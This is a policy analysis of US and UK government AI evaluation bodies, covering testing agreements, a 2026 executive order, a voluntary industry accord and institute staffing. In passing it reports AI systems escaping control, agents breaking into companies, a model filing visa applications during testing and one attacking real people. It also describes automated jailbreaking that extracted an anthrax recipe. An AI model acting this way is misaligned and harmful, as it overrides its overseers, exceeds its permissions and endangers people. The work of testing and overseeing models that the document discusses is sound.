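But faster reports would not make the government respond faster. The House chairmen compared Chinese AI to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which a congressional committee called a threat in 2012. Small carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

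## US testing of American models and the September 2026 accord

CAISI has tested American models far more often than Chinese ones but has published much less about them. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The only full reports it is known to have published on unreleased American models are the two it issued with AISI in late 2024. Since then, it has published American models' scores mainly for comparison in its reports on Chinese models.

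### What the agreements cover

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that day. Its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release and to do related research. Developers take part voluntarily, and NIST did not announce how early they must hand over a model or whether they may hold some back.

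Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so it can measure what a model could do if its safeguards failed. AISI could not do this with Mythos 5.1. Evaluators from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. These evaluators also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Findings can therefore reach several agencies without becoming public.

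### The NSA takes the classified tests

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the NSA a central role in testing AI models for hacking ability. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to other trusted partners.

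| Body | Part in testing American models |
|---|---|
| CAISI | Makes agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations |
| NSA | Helps build the classified tests, and its director decides which models are covered |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Advises on the framework and on which models are covered |
| CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | Helps build the classified tests and advises on which models are covered |
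| Treasury | Helps build the classified tests and sets up a clearing house for software flaws |

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's remit also includes biological and chemical weapons. The executive order doesn't mention CAISI. NIST's director has a say in designing the classified process, but the order doesn't list NIST among the bodies that advise the NSA's director on individual models.

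The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order's benefit as an "early look" that makes the government more aware of security risks. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers the order largely an extension of existing industry practice to more agencies. That extension could still be valuable, because the same test result may now inform decisions that CAISI has no part in, such as how the Treasury warns banks or how the NSA protects military networks.

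CAISI and AISI assessed Kimi K3 in seven days, so 30 days is enough for a quick test, but it is far too short for a health ministry that needs six months to secure its hospitals. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says an earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days.

### What stays secret

The White House finished the framework in early August and showed it to a few companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. The public therefore does not know which models it covers, where its thresholds lie or which partners get early access. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026)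 reports that much of the industry does not know either. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

CAISI lost some of its freedom to publish at about the time of the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who told the center to stop publishing its reports. The Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let it publish where possible. He argued in the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) that open findings help other researchers and had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

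CAISI still published assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, between July and September, so the halt was not complete. Officials may have made exceptions for these models, or the halt may have covered only some kinds of work.

There are good reasons to keep parts of an evaluation secret. For example, a detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help an attacker. But a score or a short warning reveals much less, and a hospital or a member of Congress can't act on a finding that only the White House and the NSA have seen.

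Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the president's AI task force. In November the White House chose him to also run the Office of the National Cyber Director until the Senate confirms a permanent head, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*. Having one person in both roles could speed up the response to an alarming test result, but if Clayton rejects a tester's warning, the tester has fewer other officials to appeal to.

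### The accord and its timetable

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

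The accord gave no dates. The companies agreed some with the task force in early December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
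| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and none of its five commitments requires them to send their findings to CAISI or another agency. Unless the companies share the audits, officials will learn only that they took place. Shared audits would give officials a new source of information, although the developer would have chosen and paid the auditors. CAISI could make the audits more credible by repeating a few of the tests.

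The accord's six signatories also differ from the companies whose models CAISI tests. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the five companies with testing agreements in May.

CISA is not on the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts say the group could therefore struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. Those operators would have to act on many of the warnings.

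### What lay behind the accord

No known public record links a CAISI finding to the accord. Other agencies took part in the center's evaluations, so officials could have known the results, but that is only weak evidence that the results influenced the accord.

The dated commitments also give no sign that CAISI influenced the accord. They concern how companies organise themselves, and none mentions a test result, a level of capability or a role for the center. If testing had found that a model could help build a weapon, limits on that ability would have been a more natural response. Secret results may still have made officials more worried in general, but the text of an agreement would not show that.

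Incidents are a better-documented cause of the accord. An Associated Press report on ABC News says the accord followed alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the August framework also came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies. In October the task force took its first action, telling companies to report and correct rogue behaviour at once. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that it acted because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. This makes it more likely that incidents also prompted the accord ten days earlier.

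In August, AISI disclosed one of these incidents, in which Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test. The disclosure added to the reports that were alarming Washington and may have helped to bring about the accord. If it did, a British testing accident influenced American policy more than any published American test score.

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that technology companies were pitching safety ideas to the White House in August to keep their federal contracts. Their influence would explain why the accord relies on auditors and boards that the companies choose, though no published draft shows which commitments they proposed. The summer's break-ins better explain the accord's timing. Both explanations can be true, because the break-ins gave companies that wanted to avoid regulation good reason to offer something.

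The influence of public opinion on the accord is hard to separate from that of the incidents, because the Associated Press attributes the growing anxiety to reports of out-of-control agents. The accord came five weeks before the midterm elections, and signing it at the White House was a visible response to that anxiety. Minutes of the talks, or drafts from before the summer's incidents, would help distinguish these causes. A CAISI briefing that proposed outside auditors would be stronger evidence of the center's influence than anything now public.

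### Models that stay inside the company

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*).

NIST said in May that CAISI has seen some unreleased models. NIST did not name them, and they may just have been awaiting launch. No public record shows whether CAISI or the NSA has tested the models that Axios described.

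The June order lets a developer ask about a model still under development, so a company could offer one it never plans to sell. But the order sets the 30 days of access by counting back from the planned release to trusted partners. A model that stays inside the company has no such date, and nothing requires the company to disclose that it exists.

This gap can undo the value of good testing. Suppose testers catch 80% of the dangerous models they see, but see only 60% of those that exist. They catch 48% of all dangerous models. In the hypothetical defence programme example, cancelling the programme after a clean result was a mistake if the detection rate was below about 49%. Officials who treated clean results on public models as if they covered the whole industry would therefore be slightly worse off than with no tests.

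Internal models matter even if the public never uses them, because companies use them to build the next generation, as AISI warned in its letter to the British prime minister.

### Information as a step towards power

One defense of advisory bodies, despite their weakness, is that they are a temporary stage before regulation. A legislature cannot sensibly set a safety threshold until somebody can measure whether a model crosses it, and a regulator needs experienced testers from its first day. If this defense is right, part of the value of CAISI's work lies in informing decisions that officials will make under laws Congress has not yet passed.

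Members of Congress have proposed several such laws. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes two in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Neither had become law by 4 December. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

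The two proposals would change the value of information in different ways. If a model needs approval, every test informs the decision to allow or stop its release, so a result that could change that decision has clear value. But a company needs no approval for a model it never releases. Evaluators inside the company could see that model and watch how it helped to build the next one, though their findings would still be worth little if nobody could act on them.

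Advising government may not lead to power. OTA advised Congress for more than two decades and ended with less power than it started with. The June order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Even some people who want a stronger CAISI seek influence over other agencies instead. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) asks Congress for that influence and for more funding. This could oblige a department to respond to a finding without giving the center any power over companies.

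### Why a regulator might learn less

If a test could block a developer's launch, the developer has reason to give the testers only what the law requires. Under the current agreements, developers often give testers models without safeguards. A law could require that too, but it could hardly make an engineer mention a worrying result that nobody had written down.

Whether power is worth this loss depends on how much developers would hide. Suppose an adviser learns enough to catch 80% of dangerous models, and somebody acts on half of its warnings, so 40% of the dangerous models are dealt with. A regulator that acted on all its warnings would do better unless developers hid enough to cut its detection rate to 40% or less. This comparison leaves out false alarms, which do more harm when a regulator can block a harmless product.

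The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars, for which one federal agency runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets the standards. It is easier for one agency to do all three for cars because testers can crash a car without the maker's help, whereas the most advanced American models run only on computers that their developers control.

The American government can already punish developers, even though CAISI cannot. In June it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. Earlier in the year, according to Gizmodo, it had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". As CAISI moves closer to the White House, developers have more reason to fear that what they tell its testers will reach the people who make such decisions. They may become less open even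 if Congress never requires them to disclose anything.

The October directive offers a way to find out. The task force warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If reported incidents then fell, the models could be behaving better or companies could be reporting less. It would be more informative to count the incidents that victims discover, as Hugging Face did in July, and check how many the developer had known about but not reported.

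## Trained staff inside government

Officials often have to judge a claim about an AI model on the day a company makes it, before any institute has run a test, so they need government staff who already understand the technology. Britain has hired several times as many of these staff as the United States. Most of their advice stays private, which makes it the hardest part of the institutes' work to value.

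### How many, and from where

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 200 staff in June 2026, over 100 of them technical, according to its job advert *Director AISI*. CAISI, the American center, does not appear to publish its headcount. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that AISI had more than three times as many staff, so CAISI probably employs fewer than 70 people. Its $15 million budget is consistent with that. IFP estimates that a technical employee would cost CAISI about $350,000 a year including overheads, so the budget would cover about 43 of them if it paid for nothing else.

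Both institutes recruited from the industry they test. AISI's leaders have come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford and GCHQ. Government Executive's *NIST adds 5 new members to its AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported that the American institute had appointed Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and he still held the post in July 2026. Transformer wrote that many people considered CAISI's technical talent among the strongest in Washington. CAISI's small size is more of a problem than the quality of its staff.

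| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in mid-2026 | About 200 | Probably fewer than 70 |
| Yearly funding before October 2026 | £66 million (about $88 million) | About $15 million |
| Top of the ordinary pay range for technical staff | £145,000 (about $195,000) | $195,200 |
| Directors who left between January 2025 and November 2026 | Two | Three, one of them after four days |

The difference in size may affect what the institutes find. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. But CAISI may also have reported weaknesses that the companies could not mention because it used classified channels.

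### Pay and hiring rules

AISI pays well by civil service standards. The top package in a 2025 advert, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, was £145,000, made up of a £68,770 salary and a £76,230 "technical talent allowance", which is an exception to the normal pay scale. Even so, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that many staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". Taking AISI's top package over $2 million a year would mean a pay cut of about 90%.

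The American figure of $195,200 is the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and NIST can pay some senior researchers more under special rules. AISI is so much bigger because Britain has funded more posts, not because of salaries, since the two governments can offer similar pay. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to devote the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does.

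Speed also matters, because leading AI researchers expect to go from application to first day in about a week. British law normally requires civil service jobs to go through fair and open competition, which takes longer. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (Civil Service Commission, 2026) describes how the regulator let AISI hire a small number of people outside open competition, provided that the roles and interviews met agreed conditions. The Commission raised the limit once AISI had shown that it could keep to those conditions, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations. Such exceptions give departments specialist skills for a fixed period, so some turnover is planned.

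AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. But the 2025 research post needed a security clearance that normally requires at least two years of residence in Britain. A researcher who arrives from California can start testing models immediately but may have to wait to do work involving secrets, such as tests that draw on knowledge of weapons.

According to the America First Policy Institute, US agencies can use direct-hire authority for technical AI jobs through 2028, which lets them skip most of the usual hiring procedure. But the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that federal hiring rules make it hard for the Commerce Department to recruit technical staff quickly and keep them. CAISI has also sought guest researchers, who can contribute without joining the civil service.

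### Departures and changes of leadership

The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. NIST laid off 73 people that year, according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute*, a machine-written summary that does not record how many of them worked at the institute. The institute could still test models, and it published its first DeepSeek evaluation that September.

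CAISI's leadership was less stable in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it, and he was gone after four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official thanked him and offered little explanation. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays the Washington Post's explanation that the White House had discovered his past at Anthropic.

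His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. It had not done so by November, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was running both the center and NIST. Reuters reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center around April. The center's staff therefore had three directors and two outside managers within a few months, which must have made it harder to know whom to warn.

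AISI's founding director, Oliver Ilott, left in 2025. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced him for about a year before returning to GCHQ. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete, who had helped to set up the institute, became director in August, with Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer. Burnikell had been at the institute from the start and had earlier worked on the government's Covid taskforce. These were orderly handovers to people who knew the institute. But AISI's chief scientist and chief technology officer also stepped down in 2026, so the institute replaced much of its top team in the year when ministers relied on it most.

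### What staff do apart from reports

Ministers sometimes need an answer within days. For example, Geoffrey Irving, who came to AISI from Google DeepMind and became its chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that in his first few days he advised on the wording of the Seoul Commitments to make sure the technical details were right. At a summit in May 2024, a month after he officially started, sixteen AI companies promised in these commitments to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Irving does not say which words he changed, and he is describing his own usefulness. Drafts from before and after his advice would show how much difference it made.

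Staff can also take what they know to other parts of government. Ilott went from AISI to run AI policy at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Jade Leung advised the prime minister while she was still AISI's chief technology officer, and Beaumont presumably took what he had learned back to GCHQ. All three were leaders, and no public record was found of an ordinary tester moving to, say, the health department, where knowledge of AI is probably scarcer. In September 2025 Britain and the United States also promised to exchange staff between their two institutes, but no record of an exchange was found.

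The third use of trained staff is to tell a sound claim from a weak one. Suppose a developer assures a minister that its safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests. That sounds safe, but a specialist would ask how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If each attempt to get past a model's safeguards independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 attempts and almost 100% in 1,000. Real attackers can automate their attempts, as AISI's testers do. A New York Times reporter watched the testers send thousands of prompts to a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make anthrax, until it gave them a recipe. The same team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest model.

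Such tests show that AISI's staff can find the weakness in a company's claim. We found no public example of a staff member telling a minister that a particular claim was weak, or of a minister changing course as a result. Advice of this kind is usually confidential, so outsiders cannot check Irving's statement that much of AISI's influence is "behind the scenes".

### Whose side the staff are on

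Testers who hope to work for an AI company later have a reason not to offend it, and those who came from one may share its assumptions. When Irving left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he valued had to happen inside AI companies. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames it partly on his "AI lab blinders". He thinks company researchers settle on a narrow range of approaches, partly through groupthink. If he is right, the habits staff bring from AI companies may matter as much as their hopes of working for one.

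His case also supports the other side, because he changed his mind after he moved and left AISI to start a nonprofit. Hiring from companies also has practical benefits. CEPA credits AISI's recruits from DeepMind and other laboratories with helping to win the companies' trust. Herbie Bradley, whom CEPA also quotes, helped set up the institute and is now founding an AI start-up in San Francisco. Neither man went straight to a big developer, but two cases prove little, and there is no published count of how many testers have.

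Staff are probably less likely to soften their testing than their advice. Red-teamers build a reputation by breaking models, and companies want to hire people who are good at it. An adviser who urges ministers to restrict a company's products has less to gain from that company.

Governments can deal with financial conflicts more directly. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026. A stake worth £10,000 at the 2023 valuation could have grown to more than £2 million, before allowing for dilution by later investors. Few testers would give up that much, so a strict rule against holding shares would probably deter some recruits.

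The White House appears to have treated Burns's past employment as disqualifying in itself. Excluding former staff of AI companies avoids one conflict of interest, but only a few companies build frontier models, so the government loses many of the people who know how the models work. Christiano kept his job despite his years at OpenAI, so the White House probably objected to Anthropic rather than to industry experience in general.

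### Dependence and size

Even the best staff can judge only the information they have access to. AISI says its work with companies gives it privileged access to how they develop their models, but The New York Times reported that its researchers are not told how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies explain their safety work but keep their training methods secret. Experts' inside knowledge also goes out of date, because someone who left a laboratory in 2023 may not know how its work has changed since. Short tours of duty are therefore less wasteful than they seem, since each new recruit brings more recent knowledge.

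AISI's hundred or so technical staff also cannot follow everything that companies with thousands of employees do. Its website lists seven areas of research, from cyberattacks to AI's influence on people's opinions, so an even split would put about 14 technical staff on each. Running a benchmark is quick, but evaluators may then have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether the model failed because a question was badly written. AISI had still not listed its planned follow-up test of Kimi K3 by late November.

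The best reply is that the institute does not need to repeat the companies' work. Even at a much larger CAISI, IFP would assign few people to testing general ability, because companies already do that well. A small team can concentrate on dangerous skills and on the claims that a decision depends on. This works only if its staff choose the right claims to check, and they could easily miss a danger that no company has mentioned.

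### What governments do without them

Many governments rely on outside expertise. Leung travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre in 2026. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to it. Other governments had to rely on Anthropic's account until AISI published its findings six days later. Irving says other governments used those findings, though we found no account of what Australia did with them.

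The United States had its own small institute, but that did not ensure that anyone used it. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found that certain prompts could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Fable 5. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who did not oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The administration then imposed the export controls that took the model offline. According to PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Anthropic replied that other models, including some anyone could download, could do the same things.

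Trained staff could have checked that reply by giving Amazon's prompts to the other models. If those models had been just as helpful to an attacker, shutting off Fable 5 would have protected nobody for long. CAISI was well placed to make the comparison. It seems to have tested Fable 5 only days before the shutdown, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. According to Transformer, CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. No public record shows whether anyone asked CAISI to compare the models before the government acted.
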